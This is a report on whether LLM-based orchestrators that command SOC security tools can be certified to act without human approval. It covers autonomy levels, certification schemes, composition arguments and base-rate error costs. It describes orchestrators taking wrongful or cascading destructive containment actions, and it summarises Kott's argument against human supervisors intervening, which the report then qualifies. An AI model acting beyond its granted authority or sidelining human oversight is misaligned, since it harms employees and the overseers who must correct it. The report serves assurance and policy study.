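# Certifying the reliability of AI systems that control other automated security tools

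## What an AI orchestrator does in a security operations centre

An AI orchestrator, in computer security, is an AI system that reads alerts and other output from several security tools and issues commands to them, such as to isolate a computer, disable an account or block traffic. Commands like these, meant to stop an attack, are called containment actions. Organisations have begun to place orchestrators built on large language models on top of security products they already own. Certifying an orchestrator means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that it is reliable enough to issue containment actions without a person approving each one. Certificates exist for many of the individual tools, but the whole arrangement is harder to certify.

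### The centre and its tools

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts and responds to attacks on them. An organisation can staff its own or hire one as a service. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work into detection, analysis and response, and the staff into tiers. Junior analysts sort the incoming alerts and pass the serious ones up. More experienced colleagues investigate those, handle major incidents and search for attackers that no alert has revealed.

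Security operations centres (SOCs) receive far more alerts than their analysts can handle. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, roughly 3,000, because the analysts were overloaded. The proportion of false alerts seems uncertain, as the same article gives up to 99% in one passage and up to 80% in another.

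Many of these alerts come from a security information and event management platform (SIEM). It collects logs from many machines, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something departs from them. It can only analyse the logs it receives. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies, gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that store its accounts. The SIEM cannot detect activity on the other two, and neither can any model that relies on it.

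Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that runs on each laptop and server. It records which programs start and which addresses they contact, and on command it can stop a program or isolate the machine by cutting its network connections. The identity system manages accounts, checks passwords and second factors such as a code on a phone, and can end a session or disable an account. Firewalls sit between networks, log the traffic and allow or block it. All of these tools accept commands from other software, which makes central control possible.

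Until recently the central controller was a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which runs playbooks. The name is confusing because a SOAR platform need not contain an AI model.

### Playbooks and models

A playbook is a response procedure written in advance, with fixed steps and conditions. In November 2023 the industry body OASIS issued a standard, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, which sets out a common format so that organisations can exchange playbooks. COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, written for people who run playbooks in software, explains that each step in this format names the step that follows it. An author can specify one next step for success and another for failure, and every branch must finish in an end step.

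A playbook for suspicious logins might check three things: whether the account has signed in from this country before, whether the second factor was correct, and whether the EDR has an open alert on the machine. These yes-or-no checks give at most eight combinations, so a reviewer can list them all, then judge and test the response to each. The playbook may still be wrong. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and isolate the user or system concerned. But the same facts lead to the same mistake every time, and someone can find and correct the branch that causes it.

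The drawback of predefined rules and playbooks is their rigidity. Mohsin and colleagues note that such rules often fail to adapt to new patterns of attack, and OASIS acknowledges that most shared playbooks need changes before they work in another organisation.

A language-model orchestrator chooses its next query or command from what it has just read. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to decide what to do next. With ten possible queries and six rounds, there are a million possible sequences, even without counting the different texts each query can return. *CAI Fluency* (2025) borrows a distinction from robotics between automation, which means executing predefined tasks, and autonomy, which requires adapting to a changing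 environment. Buyers want that adaptation, but it leaves reviewers without a list of branches to check.

Designers can combine the two approaches. In *BlueSTAR* (2026), a research system, fixed detectors act first, each on a single unambiguous event. For instance, if an outside program reads the memory of the Windows process that holds login secrets, the detector immediately ends the session. The language model then receives the detectors' decisions in its prompt and works out what to add to them.

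### One alert at 03:00

At 03:00 local time at a hypothetical company, an employee's account signs in from the employee's laptop, over a network in a foreign country.

1. The SIEM raises an alert, because this employee has never signed in at that hour or from that country. The text of the alert goes into the model's prompt, along with the orchestrator's standing instructions.
2. The orchestrator queries the identity system, which returns a month of sign-ins from the home city and a correct second factor for tonight's. That leaves open a thief who tricked the employee into approving the login, so the next query goes to the EDR. It shows an unfamiliar program that started on the laptop at 02:51 and contacted a domain. The orchestrator searches the firewall's logs for that domain and finds that no other computer in the company has ever contacted it.
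3. It reaches a verdict: somebody has stolen the account and infected the laptop.
4. It issues up to three commands. The identity system disables the account, the EDR isolates the laptop and the firewall blocks the domain.
5. It checks whether each command took effect and whether the suspicious activity has stopped. If a second laptop now contacts the domain, the loop starts again.

Everything the orchestrator found also fits an employee who has flown abroad for a meeting. It is mid-morning there, and the unfamiliar program came with the host's conference software. In that case all three commands are wrongful actions, meaning containment actions taken against something that was not part of an attack. If the orchestrator treats the activity as a business trip but a thief is responsible, the result is a missed attack, meaning a real attack that the system closes as harmless or leaves uncontained.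 The employee's calendar might show which explanation is right, but only if the orchestrator has a tool that can read it and the model uses that tool.

If the EDR's answer had left out the domain, the orchestrator would have had no reason to search the firewall's logs for it. Such omissions can happen even when every tool works correctly, because logs are long and a prompt has limited space. Nie and colleagues list the usual ways of putting logs into a prompt: inserting the raw text, retrieving selected parts, or summarising. The incident-analysis agent in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) loops through planning, running tools and summarising their output in a separate stage. Any detail missing from the summary is unavailable to later steps unless the agent looks it up again.

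The three commands also differ in reach. Isolating the laptop stops one machine, while disabling the account stops one person's work on every machine. Blocking the domain affects the whole company. All three are meant to be temporary. OASIS classifies quarantine as mitigation, which an organisation normally reverses once it has repaired the underlying problem. Reversing a command does not recover the working time lost while it was in force.

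### From playbook platforms to language models

According to Mohsin and colleagues, the earliest SOCs relied on SIEM rules and a lot of manual work. SOAR platforms and EDR followed, and with them software began to contain threats routinely. OASIS published its first playbook standard in 2021.

Military researchers were by then working on a more autonomous kind of defender. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) gives an overview of the idea, which came out of a NATO-based research project that ran from 2016 to 2020. The agent is software that runs on the system it defends, such as a vehicle or an industrial robot. It is meant for situations where malware has already got in and has cut or faked the link to the human operators, no specialist is on board, and a response may be needed within seconds. The agent therefore has to work out what is happening, plan a response, coordinate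 with other agents where it can, carry out the plan and learn from the outcome. While it acts, it separately monitors whether each action ran and what effect it had, which is the check at the end of the 03:00 loop.

Kott called the agent "a doer, not merely a watcher", and acknowledged that it may break the friendly computer it is defending, disable important software or corrupt data. No design can rule this out, so whoever deploys the agent has to weigh that risk against the possible losses from doing nothing.

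Kott also argued against having a human supervisor step in while the agent works, because people are too slow for the volume of data and the speed of events. On this view, a supervisor who intervened would do no better than a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car. People should instead shape the agent beforehand through its goals, constraints and test cases, and adjust these later when there is time. The argument is strongest for the vehicle with the severed link. A SOC has analysts at their desks and usually a working network, and a suspicious login may leave the analysts a few minutes to respond. But a mistake could do more damage in a SOC, because Kott's agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides, while an orchestrator's commands reach every account and laptop that its tools manage.

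In *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, Vinay (2025) traces the use of language models in security from GPT-3 and GPT-4 systems that could summarise an alert but not fetch a log, to agents that call tools, and then to teams of agents in which one investigates and another verifies. More recent designs restrict the model to a list of permitted tool functions, each with a fixed format, which prevents malformed commands and makes every call easy to record. Vinay points out that the format does not ensure that the model has understood the evidence. For example, a model could issue a correctly formatted command to disable the wrong employee's account.

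Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on language-model security agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026. Their central finding is that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet limited the agents' authority or made their behaviour auditable.

### How much authority

Operational authority is permission to carry out a given action on a given class of targets without prior human approval. Short of that, an orchestrator can still do a lot of useful work while a person decides. The range looks like this for the 03:00 login:

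| Level | What the orchestrator does |
|---|---|
| Read only | Queries the three tools and writes up what it found |
| Recommend | Also proposes disabling the account; an analyst does it by hand |
| Act after approval | Prepares the commands and sends them once the analyst on duty agrees |
| Act within limits and report | Disables the account at once, because the company's rules allow this for ordinary employees, and reports it; leaves the domain to an analyst |
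| Act freely | Issues any command that its access permits, against any target |

Mohsin and colleagues use another scale, with five levels from manual to fully autonomous, and match the levels to the complexity and risk of the task. *CAI Fluency* has six levels, adapted from those for driving automation and written partly for attack testing. A single rating for a whole product would hide differences in autonomy between actions, which matter for containment. The same orchestrator might disable an ordinary employee's account on its own, need approval to disable an administrator's, and only recommend blocking a domain.

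Companies selling these products in 2026 mostly say that their products act within limits, and the descriptions here are the companies' own. Pondurance said in March that its service runs "entirely autonomously", according to Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026), but the actions described are more limited. The service can end a user's sessions and revoke access tokens when it is highly confident of a compromise, force a new second factor where policy permits, and in riskier cases restrict or suspend the account pending an analyst's review. Three months later Blackpoint Cyber (2026) announced what it called the first generally available autonomous response capability. The company says the product contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at best, with human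 oversight. The release gives no figure for accounts contained by mistake.

Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026) reported in August that SentinelOne lets customers decide where the AI acts alone and where it waits for sign-off. The company counts more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, but the workflow features that turn a verdict into a response were not yet generally available. Elastic Security Labs' *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* describes a move from assistants that help analysts write queries to agents that carry out containment, which analysts can override. None of the four offers an orchestrator that acts freely.

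People who work in SOCs are warier. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, all with experience of language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as reports, and a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. They attributed the limits less to the models than to the state of their own SOCs and to colleagues' tendency to over-rely on the output. Some of the interviews predate the current products, but a better model does not remove either problem. The participants were still willing to adopt the technology, and said competition left them little choice.

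Attackers also add to the pressure to automate. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of intruders who use AI agents to work faster and attack more targets. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites a figure from Elastic, which sells defensive automation, that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the researcher Florian Roth remarks that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline still takes an hour. If a person has to approve each action, the approval may come too late to prevent theft.

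This does not mean that the model should get the authority. Roth's own solution is to reduce what attackers can reach, and CISA advises naming the staff who may contain an attack, so that nobody has to look for them at night. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the May 2026 guidance on AI agents in general from CISA and its counterparts in four other countries recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and proceeding in steps. A company that followed this advice would at first let the orchestrator run only the queries in the 03:00 case. It might later let the orchestrator disable an ordinary employee's account, but it would want much more evidence before letting a model block a domain for everyone.

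## What existing certificates cover, and why certified tools do not make a certified system

A company that wants this evidence will probably start by asking the vendor for a certificate, and security vendors hold many. But people use "certification" for at least four different things, only one of which concerns how often an orchestrator's decisions are right.

### Four meanings of certification

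The most familiar certificate covers a single version of a product. A laboratory checks one release of a firewall, for instance, against a written list of security requirements. In the 03:00 login example, the buyer would learn that the firewall blocks a domain when an authorised user orders it to, and refuses the order from anyone else. The laboratory does not assess whether this particular domain should have been blocked.

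A management-process certificate covers the vendor's organisation. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Auditors check that the vendor has made somebody responsible for its AI systems, assesses their risks, monitors them and corrects what goes wrong. If the orchestrator locked out an employee on a business trip, the buyer could expect a certified vendor to record and investigate the complaint. But the certificate contains no error rate, so two vendors could both hold it even if one's product wrongly locked out ten times as many employees as the other's.

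An authorisation to operate comes from the organisation that runs the system. In US federal agencies, a senior official reviews the security plan, test results and known weaknesses of a particular installation, and accepts the remaining risk in writing. The review at least covers the tools and network actually in use, but the official may knowingly accept a system that makes frequent mistakes if they seem tolerable. If another agency has authorised the same orchestrator, a buyer learns only that an official there accepted the risk for an organisation with different laptops, staff and travel habits.

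A measured reliability claim gives the frequency of a particular kind of error under stated conditions. For example, a vendor might claim with 95% confidence that at most one in 500 of the ordinary accounts its orchestrator disables belongs to somebody who was not under attack. The claim holds only for a given operational profile, which is the mix of cases a system meets in use and how often each occurs. A figure measured at a company whose staff never travel does not apply to one full of travelling salespeople. With a suitable profile, this is the only kind of certification that would let the buyer judge how far to trust the verdict at 03:00. The figures vendors publish often measure something else. Blackpoint Cyber's average, for example, measures only speed, and a wrongful action can be as fast as a correct one.

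### Common Criteria and its European form

The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, are the international standard for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a security target, which lists the threats, the functions that counter them and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. A laboratory then checks the exact piece of software or hardware against that document. Under Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022), the result is a statement of whether the product has met all the assurance requirements.

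Common Criteria levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. EAL7 requires a formal model of selected security policies, and Common Criteria limits its practical use to products with narrow functions that allow extensive formal analysis. A language model that reads free text is very far from meeting either condition.

The standard allows a lower-level evaluation of an orchestrator, since the object of an evaluation can be anything from a chip to a local network with all its terminals and servers. A laboratory could test that the orchestrator logs every command and takes instructions only from authorised staff. A vendor could also write a new requirement that the orchestrator disable only stolen accounts, but the laboratory would need a method for deciding whether the product meets it. It is unclear how a pass-or-fail result would apply to a system that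 is wrong once in 500 cases. In practice, a Common Criteria evaluation can test whether an orchestrator carries out and records its actions properly without testing whether it chose the right ones.

Common Criteria also leaves three checks to the buyer: that the threats in the security target match the buyer's own, that the buyer's environment meets the stated conditions, and that the buyer's staff followed the developer's instructions when installing, configuring and running the product. If any of these fails, the buyer cannot rely on the evaluation. ISO (2026) published a new edition of Part 5 of the standard, which contains the predefined levels, in April 2026 and new editions of Parts 1 and 3 in May. The new Part 1 still has chapters on a product's configurations and its operational environment.

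The EU has had its own version of the scheme, called EUCC, since February 2025. EUCC is voluntary and uses the same criteria. It sorts certificates into the levels "substantial" and "high", limits their validity to five years, and requires holders to deal with vulnerabilities found during that time. It adds nothing to Common Criteria on the correctness of autonomous actions.

### The two EU laws

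The Cyber Resilience Act sets mandatory security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

The Act lists certain "important" products in two classes. Class I includes SIEMs, identity management systems and software that quarantines malware, and manufacturers can assess these products themselves if they fully apply recognised standards. Class II includes firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems, which an outside body must always assess. The list does not include SOAR platforms or AI orchestrators, but a product's class depends on its core function, so an orchestrator built into a SIEM would probably be in Class I. A standalone orchestrator might fall into the default category, which has the lightest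 check, self-assessment by the manufacturer, even though the orchestrator has more discretion than any other component. A service that runs entirely in the vendor's cloud may not come under the Act at all.

Most of the Act's requirements concern the product's own security, such as safe default settings and protection against unauthorised access. One comes closer to covering wrongful actions by requiring a product to minimise its negative effect on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. An orchestrator that keeps isolating healthy servers arguably breaks this rule, but the Act sets no acceptable error rate and prescribes no test of containment decisions.

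The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, who must, among other things, state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. AI systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk. Recital 55, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect people, property or the physical integrity of the infrastructure, such as systems that monitor water pressure. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

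This distinction is reasonable for software that only reads alerts, but harder to defend for an orchestrator that could mistakenly isolate a computer in a power company's control room. A recital is not binding, but courts and regulators use recitals to interpret the rules, so the duty to state accuracy would not normally apply to the power company's orchestrator. If the company also used the orchestrator to judge its employees' behaviour, it could be high-risk under the heading on employment. For an ordinary security product, the AI Act does not require anyone to test whether autonomous actions are correct.

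### Government guidance and testing

NIST, the US standards agency, maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use when they authorise systems. It is now writing "overlays" for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of controls tailored from that catalogue to a particular use. It proposes five uses, including single agents and groups of agents.

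NIST's control overlays for AI agents are at an early stage. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) places the volume on agents last in a series that NIST wants to finish in 2027. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September requires federal bodies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". On that date, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposals, and the draft available for download was an annotated outline on predictive AI.

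So there is no finished agent overlay that an orchestrator could meet. A future one could address mistaken actions, since the overlays are meant to protect availability as well as confidentiality and integrity, and isolating the wrong server makes it unavailable. But the overlay would only specify safeguards, and the agency's own assessors would still have to find out how often the orchestrator was wrong.

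In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has replaced older schemes with Cyber Resilience Testing, which examines how well a product withstands attacks through its public connections. The method breaks broad principles into smaller claims that an assessor can check by reading documents, interviewing staff or auditing test results. Vendors can assess themselves or go to an approved test facility. NCSC's *Assuring technology* describes these facilities as third parties that let vendors show customers that a product is resilient.

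NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) excludes any assessment of how well a product performs its intended function, including a security function. One of its claims is that a product should verify remote management commands before acting on them. An EDR that meets this claim will reject an isolation order from an impostor, but will carry out the same order from a genuine orchestrator that has misinterpreted the evidence.

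According to *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)*, a blog post by the British standards body BSI, the scheme issues no certificates, sets no minimum level and is not required in procurement. The NCSC chose this design because a certificate may not suit the risks of the organisation that relies on it. GRC Solutions, a test facility, says it carried out the first completed evaluation, for a major maker of security products.

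The most direct official statement on agents is the May guidance from CISA (2026) and five partner agencies, which offers advice but does no testing. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the six agencies advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also consider the available evaluation methods immature. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests only partly capture real conditions, so the agencies consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If they are right, certifying that an agent acts correctly on its own would be premature.

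A buyer can still ask for evidence in the contract. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes a "system card", a standard form that supplier and customer fill in together before deployment. The card covers performance tests, attack exercises, supply-chain checks and legal review, and contract clauses oblige the supplier to share the information. The card could also include a measured reliability claim, but someone would have to measure the reliability first. The institute acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything.

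### The composition argument

Combining a certified firewall, a certified EDR and a certified identity system does not make the whole system as good as certified. A vendor may argue that it does, because the orchestrator only operates other tools and those tools have already passed their evaluations. The argument against the vendor's view has five premises.

1. Evaluators test each tool in a fixed configuration and make assumptions about its operator. Common Criteria expects the instructions for an evaluated product to permit perhaps a single configuration, or several that do not differ in ways relevant to security, because some options would make the product fail. A widely used set of requirements for network devices also assumes that administrators are trained, follow the instructions and mean no harm. If the orchestrator holds the administrator's credentials, a language model takes the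 place of that trained person. The firewall will still reject an outsider's commands, but nobody has checked the assumption about the insider.

2. The orchestrator issues sequences of commands that no evaluator tried. Suppose it controls 10 tools and each accepts 5 commands. That gives 50 commands, and 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 ordered sequences of three, counting those that repeat a command. At one minute per test, they would take nearly three months. Sequences of four would take almost twelve years. And this leaves out the targets, although disabling an intern's account is not the same event as disabling the finance director's.

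3. Harm can come from a combination of commands that all work as specified. Imagine that the orchestrator suspects an intruder at night. It disables the account of the administrator on duty, isolates the workstation from which administrators manage the security tools, and blocks the domain that the EDR vendor uses for remote support. An administrator could easily reverse any one of these commands. After all three, nobody can reverse anything until a colleague drives to the office. Order matters too. If the EDR isolates a laptop before the orchestrator has copied a suspicious program from it to an analysis server, the copying fails, whereas both commands succeed the other way round. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of the same thing in general terms: agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences and so turn minor errors into major ones.

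4. Each customer's combination differs. If a company buys ten kinds of tool and can choose among five vendors for each, there are 5¹⁰ possible combinations, or nearly ten million, before anyone has changed a setting. A laboratory that tests the orchestrator with one company's tools has tested it for that company. Its results carry over to a second company only so far as the tools, settings and staff resemble those of the first.

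5. Models and tools change after the evaluation. Common Criteria considers it probable that users will discover unknown errors once a product is in operation. If the developer then corrects the product, the old results can lose their validity, and maintaining the assurance takes a new evaluation. A security patch can thus invalidate a security certificate. EUCC softens this with a simpler procedure for minor changes. The Cyber Resilience Act uses the notion of a "substantial modification", a change that affects a product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the language model inside an orchestrator changes the part that makes every decision, even if the product keeps its name and its intended purpose.

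Certifying each tool is therefore no evidence that the orchestrator uses the tools well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly conclude that component-level analysis is insufficient for agents in general, because security risks often come from interactions between models, people, tools and safeguards rather than from an isolated flaw.

The argument does not show that the orchestrator is unreliable, and testers may not need to run all 125,000 sequences. Testers of ordinary software never try every sequence either, but group similar cases and test a few from each group. Many of the 50 commands will also be queries that change nothing. If only 15 commands change anything, 3,375 sequences remain, and a machine could run them in less than three days at one minute each.

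Grouping test cases works best when similar inputs reliably produce similar behaviour. A firewall that correctly blocks one well-formed domain will almost certainly block the next. But the agencies point out that a language model can act differently even on prompts that look identical, because of randomness in the model and differences in the surrounding context. One successful test therefore shows little about whether the model will pass the other cases in its group, or even the same case again.

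### Certifying the interfaces

Engineers who build systems from many parts have an established way to avoid testing every combination, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Computer scientists have worked on it since the early 1980s. Engineers write a contract for each part that states what the part guarantees if its surroundings satisfy a given assumption. If part 1's guarantee satisfies part 2's assumption, the two can work together, and engineers can establish that both guarantees hold without testing the pair as a whole.

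An orchestrator and its tools depend on each other, since the orchestrator relies on the EDR's answers and the EDR relies on the orchestrator's commands. Using each one's guarantee to justify the other's therefore looks circular. For guarantees of the form "this never happens", engineers can avoid the circularity by reasoning forward in time. They show that each part keeps its guarantee at the next step if all the others have kept theirs so far. If all the guarantees also hold at the start, they hold at every later step.

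Contracts for the 03:00 case might look like this:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | The order names one existing account and carries valid credentials | It disables the account and ends its open sessions within a minute |
| EDR | The order names a laptop that is switched on and online | It cuts every connection of the laptop except the one to the EDR itself |
| Firewall | The order names a correctly written domain | It blocks traffic to that domain for the whole company |
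| Orchestrator | The tools' answers are accurate and complete | It orders containment only against accounts, laptops and domains that are part of an attack |

This is the best objection to the composition argument. An evaluator would check 50 commands against their contracts instead of checking 125,000 sequences. A customer could swap one firewall for another that meets the same contract, and a vendor could update a tool without having the whole system re-evaluated, as long as the new version still kept its guarantee. Contracts can also forbid some harmful combinations. For example, a rule that at least two administrator accounts must stay enabled would prevent part of the night-time lockout.

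The three tools guarantee things a tester can observe, such as whether a session has ended. The orchestrator's guarantee, in the last row, is harder to support because it concerns whether a thief or a traveller is behind the login, and no message between the tools contains that information. A language model cannot guarantee the answer and can at best be right in some proportion of cases. Establishing that proportion requires a measured reliability claim, which the contracts were supposed to make unnecessary.

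The orchestrator's assumption that query results are complete is also unreliable. The SIEM with two directory servers missing from its logs can answer every query correctly and still omit the login that matters. The results would have to include every event relevant to the attack, and a tool's vendor cannot promise that. Finally, a contract excludes only the combinations that somebody thought of. For example, someone writes the rule about administrator accounts only after an engineer has imagined the lockout or a company has suffered one.

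Contracts are still useful because they leave the tools' behaviour to ordinary testing, so the only open problems are the orchestrator's judgement and unforeseen harmful combinations.

### Freezing the versions

A customer could also choose one combination, test it as a whole and then change nothing. The contract with the vendor would fix the language model, the standing instructions, and each tool's version and settings. The certificate would cover only this combination. It would not have to account for differences between customers or for updates, but it would not be a general certificate, and the customer could not update the system.

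An organisation can keep the language model unchanged, at least for a while. A company that runs the model on its own machines can keep the same files for years, and one that rents it can ask for a fixed version until the provider retires it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping versions for a more modest purpose, so that an organisation can return to known good behaviour after something unexpected happens.

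Security tools are poorly suited to being frozen because they have to keep up with attackers. An EDR without new detection rules will miss new malware, and an unpatched firewall may itself give attackers a way in. The company also keeps changing as it hires people, opens an office abroad and moves its e-mail to another provider. Suppose the orchestrator was tested when almost nobody travelled. A year later, a fifth of the sales staff log in from other countries every week, and the frozen orchestrator starts to lock them out. Its error rate has gone up because the operational profile has changed.

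Allowing updates and repeating the tests is a compromise that keeps the certificate current only if each test finishes before the next change. If ten tools and a model each change once a month, the system changes 132 times a year, or once every two to three days. If a complete test takes a week, the certificate is nearly always out of date. The company could release the changes together once a month, but urgent detection rules would then wait up to a month.

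A workable arrangement would probably base the amount of testing on what a change affects. New detection rules would take effect as soon as they passed a short automatic test. A new language model or new standing instructions would trigger the complete test, and the orchestrator would lose its permission to act alone until it passed. The guidance from the six agencies similarly recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw an agent's autonomy. An approval that can lapse and be restored in this way is more like an authorisation to operate than a product certificate valid for five years.

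### Evaluating the composition

Part 5 of the Common Criteria acknowledges that running a product on a certified base provides no "formal assurance of the interactions between the components". To address this, the standard includes a class of requirements called ACO for evaluating two products in combination when each has had, or is undergoing, its own evaluation.

The evaluators start with the "dependent" product, which runs on top of the "base" product. The dependent product's developer lists everything that the product needs from the base. The evaluators compare this list with what the base's own evaluation covered, since the dependent product may rely on a function that nobody examined. They then test the base's interfaces that the dependent product uses, and search the combination for weaknesses that neither product had alone.

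Three packages, CAP-A to CAP-C, define how deeply evaluators examine a composition of two products. CAP-A relies mostly on interface descriptions and earlier results, and does not need the base product's developer to take part. CAP-B adds design information and requires resistance to attackers with "basic" potential. CAP-C examines the design further and requires resistance to attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential. No package goes higher, because the evaluators of a composition do not get enough design information to imitate a more capable attacker. The two products may each have passed much stricter tests on their own. A SOC that expects professional intruders would want more resistance than this from a system that can disable any account in the company.

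Composed evaluation also fits an orchestrator badly in other ways. Class ACO covers two products in layers, where the base must be independent of the product on top of it and that product must not modify the base. The standard separately describes products that communicate over a network. Its example is an application that uses an external directory server, which is almost the same as an orchestrator that consults the identity system. For this arrangement, Common Criteria warns that the security functions of the two products may not fit together, that assumptions about one of them may be false, and that there may be unwanted side effects, and it states that none of its constructs explicitly addresses the case. A vendor could still argue that an orchestrator sits on an EDR much as an application sits on an operating system, and could repeat the procedure for each of the ten tools.

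The standard's second technique is composite evaluation, which the industry already uses widely. In its main example, the smartcard, one laboratory evaluates the chip and passes its findings to another, which evaluates the software together with the chip. ISO (2026) has kept the requirements for this in the new edition of Part 3, and *prEN ISO/IEC 15408-5*, a draft of the new Part 5 from the Greek standards body ELOT, also has a chapter on composed packages. Smartcards suit the technique unusually well because they have two main layers, the chip does not depend on the software, and a manufacturer can make millions of identical cards. An orchestrator both reads from and commands ten other tools, and hardly any two customers have the same ten.

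Even if composed evaluation were extended to networks, it would still evaluate interfaces and vulnerabilities. It might well catch a tool that accepts a forged command, or two tools that interpret the same account name differently, but it would miss a genuine command issued against the wrong employee.

The six agencies recommend starting from the whole system instead, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers at MIT developed. Analysts list the commands that a controller can issue and ask when it would be harmful to issue each one, not issue it, issue it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or not long enough. With the command to disable the employee's account, the orchestrator could lock out a traveller, leave a thief logged in, disable the account only after the thief has created a second one, or keep it disabled for two days after the employee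 has proved who she is.

Analysts can do this on paper for the company's particular tools and staff before it buys anything. They can turn the results into contracts, tests and limits on what the orchestrator may do. But the list doesn't show how often each of the four would happen, which the company needs to know when deciding whether to let the orchestrator disable accounts on its own.

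## Wrongful actions and missed attacks

A company that lets an orchestrator act alone has to count both wrongful actions, such as locking out an employee on a business trip, and missed attacks, such as leaving a thief logged in. The company learns of most wrongful actions within hours because locked-out employees call the help desk. Missed attacks can go unrecorded for months because nobody reports them.

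An orchestrator that acts on less evidence will miss fewer attacks but lock out more employees. Requiring more evidence has the opposite effect, so reducing both errors at once requires better evidence or better judgement.

### Base rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's tools raise 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from real attacks. The orchestrator recognises 99% of the attacks, mistakes 1% of the harmless alerts for attacks, and contains everything it classifies as an attack. On an average day it makes 9.9 correct containments (99% of 10) and 99.9 wrongful ones (1% of 9,990), so only about one containment in eleven responds to a real attack.

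The orchestrator's accuracy is still 99%, since it handles 9,900 of the 10,000 alerts correctly. A program that closed every alert unread would score higher, at 99.9%, and miss every attack. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how often a system takes wrongful actions or misses attacks.

The cause is the base rate, the share of alerts that come from attacks. Harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces more wrongful containments than correct ones. Better detection would hardly change this, because even perfect detection would catch only one more attack every ten days. The false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1% for half of the containments to be right, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten.

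### The threshold for acting

Whether 100 wrongful containments a day are too many depends on what they cost. Let *p* be the probability that the target is part of an attack, *C* the cost of a wrongful action, and *D* the loss that acting would avert if the attack is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pD*. Acting is therefore cheaper when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

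*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

For an ordinary laptop, again with invented figures, a mistaken isolation costs $200 (half a day of one person's work) and a timely one prevents $20,000 of damage. The threshold is 200/20,200, or about 1%. For a payment server, a mistaken isolation stops all card payments and costs $400,000, while a justified one prevents a $600,000 theft, so the threshold is 40%. In the base-rate example, an alert that the orchestrator classifies as an attack has a 9% chance of being one. On that evidence, the company should isolate the laptop but leave the payment server running.

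The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but a SOC can also ask an analyst. That costs the analyst's time, say $50, plus whatever the attacker does in the meantime, say $5,000 of damage through the laptop or $150,000 through the server. If the analyst always judges correctly, the expected costs at *p* = 9% are:

| Target | Act at once | Ask an analyst | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $182 | $500 | $1,800 |
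| Payment server | $364,000 | $13,550 | $54,000 |

The same verdict therefore justifies immediate action on one machine and a phone call about the other. Whether an orchestrator is reliable enough to act depends on the action and the target.

*C* also grows with repetition. If the same sales team loses access to its laptops every week, people will start working on personal machines that the SOC can't see, which costs far more than $200 each time.

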